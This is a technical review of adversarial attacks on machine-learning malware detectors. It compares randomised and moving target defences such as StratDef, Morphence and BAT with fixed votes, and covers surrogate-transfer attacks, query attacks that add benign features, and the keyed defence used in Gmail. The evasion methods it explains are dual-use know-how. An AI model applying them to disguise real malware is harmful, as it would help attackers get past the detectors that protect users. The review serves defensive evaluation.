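If the defender had picked one of the five models at random and kept it, the first sample would have had a 20% chance of success no matter how often the attacker submitted it. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call random defences' weakness against repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They tested it on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies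 of a picture and takes a majority vote. The defence withstood repeated submissions better when it reused the same noise than when it drew fresh noise each time, even with 100 noisy copies per picture, the number its designers had used.

How much the Nag Factor matters depends on what the attacker wants. If an attacker sends the sample to ten computers and each picks a model at random, the sample gets into two of them on average. If all ten use the same fixed model, it gets into all of them or none, and the average is still two. Picking at random is worse if one infected computer is enough to compromise a company, but it makes it much less likely that all ten are infected. The formula also assumes that the attacker can keep trying. A detector that permanently blocks a file after one alarm would stop identical resubmissions, though perhaps not copies with trivial changes.

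### A game between two models

Mixing models is most useful when each one is strong where the other is weak. Suppose a defender has models A and B, and an attacker can choose between attacks a and b. The table shows the percentage of malware each model detects under each attack, including a third attack, c, which the attacker doesn't have yet.

| Attack | Model A | Model B | Each model half the time |
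|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| b | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| c | 15% | 15% | 15% |

An attacker who knows that the defender always uses A will choose attack a, and A will detect only 10%. If the defender always uses B, the attacker will choose b, and B will detect 20%, so B is the better single model.

Now suppose the defender uses A with probability p. The detection rate is 0.7 − 0.6p against attack a and 0.2 + 0.4p against attack b. The two are equal at p = 0.5, where both are 40%. Any other p makes one of the attacks more effective, so an even mix is the best choice, and it doubles the guaranteed detection rate from 20% to 40%. The attacker can hold any defender to 40% by using attack a 40% of the time and attack b 60% of the time.

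Once the attacker has c, the even mix guarantees only 15%. Using B alone also guarantees 15%, so mixing gains nothing. Attack c only has to work well on both models, even if it isn't the best attack on either.

This calculation assumes the attacker knows the probabilities but not which model will answer next. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls such an attacker an "oblivious adversary" and gives essentially the condition that attack c violates: randomising helps when several models are equally good and no single input defeats them all. With more models and attacks, the defender can solve a larger table by linear programming, as *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) does. MTDeep and StratDef use similar games.

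### Random draws against a stronger attacker

Real attackers can choose from more than a short list of attacks. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which the attacker can make any small change to each input but incurs a small penalty for doing so. They proved that this game has no equilibrium if both sides play fixed strategies. Whenever a defender adapts a classifier to the best attack on it, a different attack becomes the best one. They also proved that a defender can improve on any fixed classifier by sometimes using a second one, trained to resist the best attack on the first.

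In the paper's toy example, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight points. Adversarial training reduces this only to seven, because moving the boundary protects some points but exposes others. A random mixture lowers the average slightly further, to 6.5, because many attacks then work only half the time.

Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). It trains one network adversarially and a second on the adversarial examples that fool the first. At test time, it picks one of the two at random, usually the first. On CIFAR-10, the pair correctly classified 55% of pictures under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

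Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack in that test had been too weak. It followed the direction that most increased the two networks' average error. They proved for linear classifiers that this direction can fail to fool either model, even when a small change in another direction would fool one of them. Their attack, ARC, works through the models one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen, and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the ensemble's average accuracy. One BAT pair had an accuracy of 61.1% under the older attack and 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone scored 45.7%, so choosing randomly between the two was worse than always using the first.

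They also tested three networks that a different method had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the other two, but none of those made for itself. Against examples made for a single network, choosing one of the three at random with equal probability would therefore classify (0 + 87 + 87)/3 = 58% correctly. Under ARC, accuracy was 14.9%. An attacker can build one example that fools several models at once, so low transfer between pairs of models is weak evidence that a pool is safe.

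In a second paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when drawing between two models helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the share of inputs on which an attacker can make each model fail. Let R be the share on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same change. Randomising beats the better model if and only if

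R > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best draw is then always even, and the attacker succeeds on (η₁ + η₂ − R)/2 of the inputs. For example, suppose an attacker can evade the first detector with 60% of malware samples and the second with 70%. If R is 30%, an even draw lowers the evasion rate to 50%. If R is only 5%, an even draw gives 62.5%, so the defender does better with the first detector alone. The torch app doesn't count towards R, because the attacker can alter it to fool both models at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag expect R to be small in practice for this reason.

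Dbouk and Shanbhag also found a limit for larger pools. If the models' risks run from η₁ for the strongest to η_M for the weakest, choosing among them at random cannot bring the risk below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. Five models that each fail on 60% of inputs could in theory have a combined risk of 12%, but only if the attacker could never fool two at once. For BAT, they report that an attacker can make the second network fail on every input. Since the first failed on more than half, the pair's accuracy could not have exceeded 50%, and the earlier figure of 61.1% was impossible.

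A random draw can never do worse than its weakest model, but a fixed ensemble that averages its models' scores can. Dbouk and Shanbhag also built BARRE, a method that trains each new network against attacks on the whole ensemble. Five small networks trained this way reached 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ARC, which is better than the 42.0% for one adversarially trained network but far from the theoretical limit.

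*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extends the condition to any number of models. It defines the "matching penny gap" for each input as the total probability of the models an attacker can fool separately, minus the largest total probability of models the attacker can fool with one change. The name comes from a guessing game in which a predictable player loses. If an attacker can fool each of five equally likely models, but at most two at once, the gap is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The risk of the random draw equals the average risk of the models minus the average gap across inputs.

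Switching between detectors adds no protection against evasion if they differ only in their alarm thresholds. Suppose two detectors assign the same malware score to any given program, but one raises the alarm at a lower score. Any modified program that gets past this stricter detector also gets past the other, so choosing between them at random can't prevent more evasion than always using the stricter one.

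### Fixed rules can do as well

All these comparisons are between a random draw and a single model from the pool, but a defender could also combine the models in a fixed way. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for any random draw between two-class models, some fixed weighted vote among the same models is at least as robust. This result applies to malware detectors because they have two classes.

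With two equally likely detectors, the two obvious fixed rules are to raise the alarm if either detector flags the program, or to raise it only if both do. The table shows how often each approach makes an error.

| Situation | Random draw | Alarm if either flags it | Alarm only if both flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that can fool neither detector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware that can fool one, but not both at once | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
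| Malware that can fool both at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benign program that neither flags | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign program that one flags | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Benign program that both flag | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the random draw's error is the average of the two fixed rules' errors. So for any mix of programs, one of the fixed rules must do at least as well as the draw. For example, the "either" rule always catches the torch app with its three additions, which a random draw misses half the time.

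That rule also produces more false alarms. A defender with a strict limit on false alarms may find the random draw a useful compromise, although adjusting the detectors' thresholds could achieve something similar. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues count only the worst the attacker can do, so their theorem is compatible with the one by Pinot and colleagues, who penalise the attacker for altering inputs.

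Security engineers have used a similar idea outside machine learning. Evans and colleagues describe systems that run several variants of a server on the same input and treat any difference in behaviour as a sign of attack. If no input can compromise all the variants at once, the defender doesn't have to keep any key secret. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes another way to remove randomness from a classifier, by fixing several random draws in advance and letting the resulting classifiers vote.

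The case for randomising is stronger when there are more than two classes. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed data for which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk. Evidence that randomness helps image classifiers, which usually have many classes, may therefore not apply to two-class malware detectors.

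A random draw has the practical advantage that only one model has to run. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, a random draw from four small BARRE networks classified 46.4% of pictures correctly under attack, while a fixed ensemble of four scored 46.3% and needed four times as much computation per picture.

Lucas and colleagues compared random defences with fixed versions of the same defences, using attackers who had full knowledge of the models. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each used at least five noisy copies. The difference was larger for DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with the same noise every time. They conclude that most of the protection comes from cleaning the picture, and recommend avoiding randomness where possible.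 However, alternating between just two noise patterns raised DiffPure's accuracy by 16 percentage points, to 83%, and three patterns were as good as fresh noise.

Their recommendation applies to attackers who can see inside the models. They acknowledge that randomness makes black-box query attacks harder. The result on fixed votes doesn't cover this advantage, because it concerns whether a successful alteration exists, not how many queries an attacker needs to find it.

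## Do attacks built on surrogate models carry over to a moving detector?

Attacks built on a surrogate can still succeed after the defence stops using the model that the surrogate imitates, if the old and new models share weaknesses. Rashid and Such tested how often this happens with malware.

### The Rashid and Such tests

Rashid and Such configured the four moving target defences as closely as they could to the original papers:

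| Defence | Settings |
|---|---|
| DeepMTD | 20 student networks, noise intensity 0.3, agreement threshold 0.6 |
| Morphence | 4 student networks, 3 of them adversarially trained, query budget of 1,000 |
| MTDeep | 5 neural networks, with probabilities calculated for the case where every input is an attack |
| StratDef | The "variety" pool and game-theoretic probabilities, prepared for a strong attacker at full intensity |

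The researchers also tested three defences that don't move. Two use the same models as StratDef but combine their verdicts by vote. One follows the majority, and the other labels a program as malware if any model does. The third is a single neural network with adversarial training, using extra adversarial examples equal to a quarter of its training data. Since the voting defences share StratDef's models, comparing them with StratDef shows the effect of choosing a model at random. All four moving defences were at least 90% accurate when nobody was attacking.

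The programs came from two collections of Android apps, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. The AndroZoo apps date from 2017 and 2018 and have labels based on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus scanners. Rashid and Such counted an app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as benign if none did, and discarded the rest.

| | DREBIN | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR |
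|---|---|---|---|
| Benign programs used | 5,560 | 15,778 | 19,696 |
| Malicious programs used | 5,560 | 15,778 | 19,696 |
| Features | 58,975 | 10,000 | 22,761 |
| Programs available for querying the target to train surrogates | 1,423 | 1,494 | 1,513 |
| Malware samples the attacker tries to disguise | 229 | 234 | 230 |

The black-box attacker submits the programs in the fourth row to the target detector and trains surrogates on its verdicts. The gray-box attacker uses the defender's training data instead.

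On Android, the attacker may add requested permissions, hardware requests and intents (messages that apps use to ask for actions) but not remove them. The attacker may add or remove application components, API calls and network addresses, but may not change the permissions that the code actually uses. The add-only rule for SLEIPNIR results from how the LIEF software library extracted its features from the Windows files.

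The main measure is the evasion rate:

evasion rate = adversarial examples that evade the target detector / adversarial examples that evade the surrogates.

The evasion rate counts only samples that already fooled the surrogates, so it measures how well attacks carry over rather than how much malware gets through. If an attacker alters 200 malware samples, 50 fool the surrogates, and 40 of those also fool the target, the evasion rate is 40/50, or 80%, although only 20% of the altered samples got through.

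### One sample against several models

Earlier attacks often used one neural network as the surrogate, or several neural networks. Rashid and Such tested both approaches and designed a third, which works as follows:

1. The attacker trains four surrogates of different kinds: a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine.
2. The attacker picks one surrogate and runs a standard attack on it, such as FGSM. These attacks produce fractions, so the attacker rounds every feature to 0 or 1.
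3. The attacker reverses any change that breaks the rules for that platform.
4. The attacker checks that the sample still fools the surrogate it was made for, since step 3 may have undone the work, and then tries it on the other surrogates. Only a sample that fools at least three of the four goes to the target detector.

The check in the last step makes the attack suitable for a target that may change models. A random draw protects against samples that fool only some models in the pool, and the check tends to discard those samples. If models A and B were the surrogates and a sample had to fool both, the torch app with its three additions would fail the check. The version that also hides the identity-number call would pass, and it would evade whichever of the two models the defence drew.

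The attacker runs the check on their own computer, so failed attempts use no queries and raise no alarms. The attacker also doesn't need to know anything about the defence. Rashid and Such compare this to trying a database attack on a server without knowing whether the server has that kind of database.

### Results for the black-box attacker

The table gives the average evasion rate across all attack strategies and the highest rate against any defence. The highest rates all came from the attack that used four kinds of surrogate and the three-out-of-four check.

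| | DREBIN | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average evasion rate | 56% | 50.3% | 12.9% |
| Highest evasion rate | 96.3% | 96.1% | 42.3% |

On the Android datasets, this attack evaded most defences more than 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for the two older strategies. On SLEIPNIR it peaked at over 40%, compared with about 10%. Some of the improvement comes from the check, which removes weak samples before they can count as failures. A higher rate therefore means that each sample the attacker submits is more likely to evade detection, but not necessarily that more malware got through.

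StratDef had the lowest evasion rates overall, and on AndroZoo less than 1% of the examples evaded it. This is impressive, but Rashid and Such designed StratDef and had prepared it for a similar strong attacker. Morphence's average evasion rate on SLEIPNIR was also low, at about 1%.

StratDef's results are harder to credit to movement because veto voting did well with the same models. The two were generally the most robust defences on DREBIN, and nothing evaded veto voting on SLEIPNIR. These results fit the theory that a fixed vote can do at least as well as a random draw, though veto voting also raised many false alarms.

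The single adversarially trained network is the other important comparison, because it is much simpler to run than a pool. Rashid and Such found that most defences were no better than this network. On AndroZoo, three of the moving defences may even have been worse. Once the surrogates had more than 100 labelled samples to learn from, the attack evaded nearly all the moving defences more than 80% of the time, whereas StratDef and the defences that don't move showed "significant robustness". (Elsewhere Rashid and Such include single-model defences among those evaded more than 65% of the time on Android data, which is hard to square with this. Neither account shows a general advantage for moving.)

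The attacker needed little information. On the Android datasets, attacks built on surrogates trained with just two labelled samples evaded detection about 40% of the time. The evasion rate rose past 90% against some defences as the number of samples grew, then levelled off. On SLEIPNIR, the rate varied more and peaked at 53%.

An attacker can't learn much about a detector from two verdicts. A surrogate trained on one malicious and one benign program can learn little more than which features distinguish the two, and an attack on it makes the malware look more like the benign program. If such attacks succeed four times in ten, much of the evasion probably comes from weaknesses common to any model trained on such features. An attacker can still exploit those weaknesses after the defender changes models.

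Morphence provides a more direct test of expiry, because it replaces its pool of models once a query budget is used up. An attacker who labels more than 1,400 programs exceeds that budget, so some of the verdicts come from one pool and some from the next. Rashid and Such found that the evasion rate against Morphence fluctuated on the SLEIPNIR dataset, which they attribute to Morphence renewing its models, but evasion was still possible after the budget ran out.

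The rates on SLEIPNIR are low because attackers may only add features, which gives them fewer ways to change a verdict. Movement doesn't explain the low rates, since they also apply to defences without it. Under the add-only rule, the torch app could still add its three harmless features and pass model A, but it couldn't hide the identity-number call, so model B would still catch it.

The evasion rate counts only samples that fooled the surrogates, so those samples must also have carried over less well. A plausible reason is that, with fewer changes permitted, a sample ends up only just on the benign side of a surrogate's boundary, and a slightly different model classifies it as malicious. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. But it suggests that features which are hard to change can protect a detector more than movement does.

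### When the attacker has the training data

The gray-box attacker seems to have a large advantage. Based on the stated proportions, the defender's training data contains about 7,100 programs for DREBIN and 25,200 for SLEIPNIR, roughly 5 and 17 times as many as the black-box attacker can label.

The results were still similar. On DREBIN the evasion rate exceeded 55% across the moving defences, and on AndroZoo it mostly exceeded 80%. On SLEIPNIR the attack evaded the weaker defences more than 95% of the time, but Morphence and veto voting resisted it well. Fewer than ten examples got past majority voting, and none got past StratDef. In general, the training data helped the attack against the weaker defences but not against those that behaved less predictably.

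Rashid and Such offer two explanations. One is that the black-box surrogates learn from the target's verdicts, including its mistakes. If the target labels some malware as benign, a surrogate trained on its verdicts can learn the same error, which an attacker can then exploit. A surrogate trained on the correct labels is not trained on those mistakes.

Their other explanation is overfitting, where a surrogate learns peculiarities of its training data that other models don't share. An attack that exploits those peculiarities won't transfer. To test this, they trained surrogates on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. On SLEIPNIR, the Windows dataset, the attack worked best with 25% and got worse as the amount increased, although the rates against DeepMTD and MTDeep hardly changed. On DREBIN, the Android dataset, the average rate fell between 25% and 75% but rose again at 100%. Overfitting therefore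 explains the Windows results better than the Android ones.

Against several of these moving target defences, surrogates trained on the defence's verdicts did as well as or better than surrogates trained on the original data. This counts against the idea behind the defences, because if they changed quickly enough to make their verdicts useless, surrogates trained on those verdicts should do worse.

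Rashid and Such also tested universal perturbations, which for malware are fixed sets of changes that an attacker can reuse on many programs. A malware author would find them very convenient, because one recipe could disguise a whole collection. They worked poorly:

| | DREBIN | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average evasion rate | 20% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Highest evasion rate | 77% | 14.1% | 21% |

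DeepMTD and MTDeep were the easiest to evade, and on the two newer datasets most defences withstood the attack completely. But Rashid and Such tested a mild version of the attack. They searched the gray-box attacker's existing adversarial examples for sets of changes that recurred across more than one program. An attacker who instead searched for the one set that works on as many programs and models as possible might get better results.

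### Detectors that read different features

Within each dataset, all the models in the four defences use the same list of features, and switching between models cannot remove this limitation. If the attacker adds a popular web address, it becomes part of every model's input. Detectors that examine a program in different ways might have less in common.

In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this with three very different detectors for Windows programs. The first, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The second is a random forest that reads the text found in the file and summary statistics, such as how often each byte value occurs. The third, ssdeep, cuts a file into chunks, computes a short code for each and compares the result with those of known files.

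They rewrote actual programs, not just lists of features. Their software moved pieces of code to another part of the file, added instructions that do nothing and replaced instructions with equivalent ones. They aimed to evade one detector at a time, then tested the rewritten programs on all three.

The programs rewritten to evade MalConv reduced its detection rate from 80% to 38%. The same programs reduced the forest's rate only from 77% to 74% and ssdeep's from 100% to 97%. When the forest was the target, its own rate fell from 60% to 46% while MalConv's stayed at 84%. When ssdeep was the target, its rate collapsed from 100% to 17%, the forest's fell from 85% to 75%, and MalConv's stayed at 81%. (The starting rates differ because the software could not process every program for every target.)

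Salman and colleagues managed to carry out all three attacks on 606 malware samples. The table shows the percentage of those samples caught by each detector and by two fixed ways of combining the detectors. The column for a random draw is calculated from their figures and assumes that each detector is equally likely to be drawn.

| Attack aimed at | MalConv | Forest | ssdeep | Random draw | Majority vote | Alarm if any flags it |
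|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.7% | 72.8% | 100% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 100% |
| MalConv | 39.8% | 61.9% | 97.2% | 66.3% | 76.4% | 98.7% |
| Forest | 89.3% | 61.1% | 97.5% | 82.6% | 94.7% | 99.8% |
| ssdeep | 76.2% | 66.3% | 10.4% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 99.5% |

These detectors have much less in common than the models in a typical pool, which should help any defence that uses several. But the figures support combining the detectors more than switching between them. The majority vote catches more malware than the random draw in every row. An attacker who chose the most damaging attack would reduce the random draw's detection rate to 51.0%, below the 61.1% that the forest alone catches in its worst case. Flagging a program when any detector flags it catches the most malware, but it also flagged 40% of the unaltered benign programs.

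The experiment may also make the detectors look more independent than they would be in practice. ssdeep started at 100% because its database contained the original versions of the test programs, so it only had to recognise altered copies of known malware. More importantly, unlike Rashid and Such's local check, none of the attacks was designed to fool two detectors at once.

Salman and colleagues argue that fooling several detectors would require more changes, and that heavy rewriting is itself suspicious. They trained a classifier to distinguish programs rewritten to evade ssdeep from the originals. It was right 97.5% of the time when tested with the 20 most altered programs and 52.5% of the time with the 20 least altered, little better than guessing. The trend supports their argument, but the tests are small.

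Other researchers found more transfer between unlike detectors. *MAB-Malware* (2020) describes transfer between MalConv and a decision-tree model as "quite high", even though MalConv reads raw bytes and the decision-tree model uses 2,350 extracted features. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) suggests this can happen because detectors that extract features differently may still rely on the same properties of a program.

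Salman and colleagues note that neural networks trained on whole files tend to classify them based on the file header. They deliberately excluded the header from their own tests, which may have removed one weakness that MalConv and a feature-based model would otherwise have shared.

Results from commercial scanners are also mixed. *URET* (2023) reports an experiment with 38 altered malware files on VirusTotal. The scanners' average detection rate fell from 82% to 58%. The worst scanner caught only 6% of the altered files, but the best still caught 91%. Salman and colleagues also saw detection fall on VirusTotal, but few of their altered malware files escaped more than half of the scanners. The effectiveness of a defence that switched among commercial scanners at random would therefore depend heavily on which scanners it included.

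### Detectors that switch between hardware counters

Some detectors monitor how a program behaves on the processor instead of analysing its file. Modern processors have hardware performance counters, which count events such as cache misses (data missing from fast memory) and branch misses (the processor's wrong predictions about which instruction comes next). A classifier can learn which counts are typical of malware.

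In 2017, Khasawneh and others showed that an attacker could reverse-engineer hardware-based malware detectors and evade them by injecting code into the malware. They proposed RHMD ("resilient hardware malware detectors"), which switches randomly between different detectors to make them harder to imitate. *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu, 2020) applies the same idea to a newer attack, in which harmless code runs alongside the malware and drives up particular counters until the readings look benign.

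The defence has two classifiers that read different counters. One uses branch instructions, branch misses, bus cycles and cache misses, and the other uses cache references, processor cycles and instructions. The detector takes readings at short intervals, such as every 10 milliseconds, and picks one of the classifiers at random each time.

They trained the classifiers on 300 malicious and 300 benign programs running on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and tested them on 50 new malware samples. The table shows what they call precision, which here is the detection rate because the test contained only malware.

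| | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed classifier, no attack | 74.2% | 72.1% |
| One fixed classifier, under attack | 54.0% | 51.0% |
| Random switching, under attack | 72.4% | 73.2% |

Switching restored almost all of the performance lost to the attack. It also remained effective when Kuruvila and colleagues increased the number of extra branch misses from 10 million to 40 million. At 40 million, a fixed neural network fell to 46.2%, while the switching defence scored 77.7%. On a different type of processor, with only 15 malware samples, switching raised the neural networks' score from 44.7% to 72.8%, compared with 84.3% before the attack.

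The improvement seems to come mostly from reading a different selection of counters rather than from random switching. When a detector picks between two classifiers with equal probability, its detection rate is the average of theirs. If the attack had reduced one neural network to 51%, the other would have needed about 95% to bring the average up to 73%, and none of the classifiers in the study was that good. Both classifiers must therefore have withstood the attack fairly well. A fixed classifier that read the same counters might have done just as well, but Kuruvila and colleagues didn't test one under attack.

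They also didn't redesign the attack for the new defence. It targeted the counters that the old detector used, mainly branch misses and cache-load misses. They argue that an attacker would struggle to manipulate more than two or three sets of counters at once and can't lower a count after inflating it. Those obstacles are real, and they resemble the rule on SLEIPNIR that an attacker may only add features, but they would also hinder an attack on a fixed detector.

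Kuruvila and colleagues put the chance of guessing the defender's setup at about 1 in 10^1864. A processor with 20 counters, of which a classifier can read up to four at a time, allows

20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,195

different classifiers, and a defender can choose any group of two or more from these. The number of possible groups is 2^6195 − 6,195 − 1, which gives the enormous figure. It would matter if the attacker had to identify the exact group, as one has to find an exact password. An attacker using surrogates only needs a sample that fools most of the models the defender is likely to use.

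When Kuruvila and colleagues enlarged the pool from two classifiers to five, the detection rate under attack fell from 76.0% to 65.5% for neural networks and from 71.0% to 61.5% for decision trees, because the additional classifiers had to use less informative counters. Using the best classifier on every other turn raised the rates to 71.5% and 65.8%, respectively.

### Transfer to a system in use at Google

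In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied whether attacks transfer to part of Gmail's defences. They measured what happens when a defender replaces a model that attackers know with one they don't, which is the basic step in any defence that works by replacing models, though they did not test a moving target defence.

Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. If an attacker makes a malicious PDF look like another type of file, it goes to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and Google had published the model it used in Gmail. With full access to the model, they could fool it 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the files. With the Gmail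 team's permission, they sent a malicious PDF from one of their own accounts to another, although they also had to remove its file extension.

The simplest defence is to retrain the model from a different random starting point and keep the new version secret. Nasr and colleagues made adversarial examples for one such model and tried them on another. With 10 changed bytes, the success rate was 35%. This is a considerable improvement for the defender and takes very little effort, but it disappeared when the attacker trained more surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them together. Even one additional surrogate noticeably raised the success rate, and with many of them the attack succeeded almost as often as an attack on the target itself.

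They tried several other ways to make the secret model different:

- A different architecture reduced transfer, but surrogates with a variety of architectures recovered some of the loss.
- Reading bytes from secret positions in the file made a single surrogate much less useful. An attacker with thousands of surrogates, each reading from different positions, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Sending test files to find out the likely positions made the attack cheaper.
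- Training the public model to have different weaknesses from the secret one worked until the attacker trained more surrogates by the same method.

After all of these changes, the new model still shares something with models an attacker can train, and the attacker can find it with enough surrogates. A defender who retrains regularly would face the same problem after each replacement, because the attacker's surrogates cover the likely successors as well as the current model. The Google results don't show how quickly an attacker could do this, or whether frequent replacement would make the attack too expensive.

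The remedy that worked best scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the model. Nasr and colleagues used a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes ten or more. Full encryption would have left no patterns for the model to learn, but with one round the model was still accurate enough to use. Even an attacker with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key, needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since deployed this defence in Gmail.

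Changing the key is closer to randomising memory addresses in ordinary software than changing the weights is, because an attacker who knows how one key scrambles a file learns little about how another does. However, the key protects only against transferred attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker who works directly on the deployed model, without surrogates, succeeds more often.

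## Can an attacker get past a moving detector by querying it repeatedly?

In a query attack, the attacker tests each change on the target detector itself, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from a surrogate model. In Rashid and Such's tests, query attacks got past defences that had stopped nearly all surrogate-based attacks. They usually did so within 100 to 150 queries.

### How the attack works on malware

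The attacker copies features from benign programs into the malware until the detector's verdict changes. The attack fails if the attacker runs out of features to copy or reaches the query limit first. Rashid and Such set that limit at up to 500 queries.

The black-box attacker picks features at random and, on Android, may also remove some that the benign program lacks. The gray-box attacker only adds features, starting with the most common, and can use the same ranking for every malware sample.

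These attacks need few queries because each step switches a feature fully on or off, whereas an attack on an image classifier may need thousands of tiny steps. Reducing the number of features the detector uses doesn't help. When Rashid and Such cut an ordinary neural network to 500 features, the gray-box attack evaded it every time on both DREBIN and SLEIPNIR.

In both versions of the attack, the attacker uses the detector's verdict only to decide when to stop, not to choose the next feature, so a change of model can't make earlier verdicts misleading. Each added feature tends to make the program look more benign to any model. The attacker keeps these features when the model changes, whereas someone guessing a secret key byte by byte has to start again when the key changes.

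### Results

The attacker uses no surrogates here, so the evasion rate is the share of malware samples that get past the detector. This is a harder test for the attacker than the rate used for surrogate attacks, which left out samples that had failed against the surrogates.

| | DREBIN | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, average evasion rate | 72% | 90.3% | 69% |
| Black-box, highest evasion rate | 99% | 100% | 91% |
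| Gray-box, average evasion rate | 84.6% | 79.6% | 91% |
| Gray-box, highest evasion rate | 99% | 100% | 94% |
| Queries needed against most defences, black-box | Under 100 | Under 100 | Under 150 |

The evasion rate rose with the query cap, since a higher cap gives slow attacks time to finish. The attack was faster when the attacker knew which features were common. Fewer than 80 queries were enough against most defences on DREBIN, and the average number of queries on SLEIPNIR fell by 44%.

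The query attack's results differed most from the surrogate attacks' results on SLEIPNIR. Black-box surrogate attacks had an average evasion rate of only 12.9% there, and none evaded veto voting. The add-only rule still limited the black-box query attack somewhat, but it no longer prevented evasion.

On AndroZoo, the attacker with more knowledge did worse on average, which looks odd. The gray-box average is almost 11 percentage points lower than the black-box average, although Rashid and Such write that it is about 20% higher. Their figure roughly fits SLEIPNIR, where the gray-box average is 22 points higher.

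The way Rashid and Such averaged their results may explain this. The gray-box averages cover all the query caps, including low ones that cut many attacks short. The black-box averages are described only as covering all defences, so they may come from attacks with the full 500 queries. Suppose an attack always succeeds within 500 queries and takes 50 on average. Its evasion rate is 100% at a cap of 500, but only (500 − 50)/500 = 90% when averaged evenly over all caps from 0 to 500. Such a difference would be large enough to explain the drop on AndroZoo. It would also mean the gray-box attacker's advantage on the other two datasets is larger than the reported averages suggest.

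Another possible reason is that only the black-box attacker removes features. But this was also true on DREBIN, where the gray-box attacker did better.

### Which defences held up longest

StratDef and veto voting did best on DREBIN, where the black-box attack evaded each of them only about 20% of the time. If the 72% average weights all seven defences equally, the attack evaded the other five about 93% of the time on average. DeepMTD, MTDeep, majority voting and the single adversarially trained network offered little protection.

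StratDef did much worse on AndroZoo. Less than 1% of the examples built on surrogates had evaded it there, but the black-box query attack had an average evasion rate of 90.3% across the seven defences. Even if the attack evaded the other six every time, it must have evaded StratDef at least 32% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, the gray-box attack on SLEIPNIR must have achieved an average evasion rate of at least 73% against every defence. Rashid and Such still describe veto voting as robust in this case, which is hard to reconcile with their average.

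StratDef's random choice of model made successful samples less reliable on two datasets. Rashid and Such submitted each successful sample 100 times and measured how often it evaded detection, which they called the repeat evasion rate. After the black-box attack, StratDef's average rate was 53.9% on SLEIPNIR and 53.5% on AndroZoo, compared with 100% for every other defence. A query attack can succeed because StratDef happened to choose a model that the sample evades, even though other models in the pool would still catch it. A malware author may be content with a sample that works half the time. On DREBIN, the few samples that evaded StratDef did so every time.

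Morphence did slightly better against query attacks than the other moving defences, mainly when the attacker was limited to a small number of queries. With more queries, particularly in the gray-box attack, both Morphence and StratDef let a lot of malware through.

### Why the query budget runs out too late

Morphence replaces its models after a budget of 1,000 queries, but most attacks ended after about 100. If nobody else is using the detector, a 100-query attack that starts at a random point in the budget has about a one in ten chance of running into a model change. An attacker who discovers the budget can time the attack to avoid a change.

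Other people's queries also count towards the budget. If the attacker sends one query in ten, the models will change about once during the attack. The attacker may then need some extra queries, but the change doesn't remove the benign features already in the malware.

If the defender lowered the budget to 100, four spare pools would last only 40 seconds at 0.1 seconds per answer (4 × 100 × 0.1), so the defender would need to have a new pool ready within that time.

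### Watching the queries

Rashid and Such point out that a moving target defence can't detect attacks. They recommend combining it with stateful detection, which monitors the stream of queries for signs of an attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this method for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their monitor compared each query with earlier ones from the same account, so an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.

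*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compares queries across all users. It rounds the pixel values, cuts each picture into segments and computes a hash for each segment, a short code from which nobody can recover the original. A selection of these codes serves as the picture's fingerprint. A small change to a picture leaves most of the codes unchanged, so Blacklight rejects a query if too many of its codes match those of an earlier picture.

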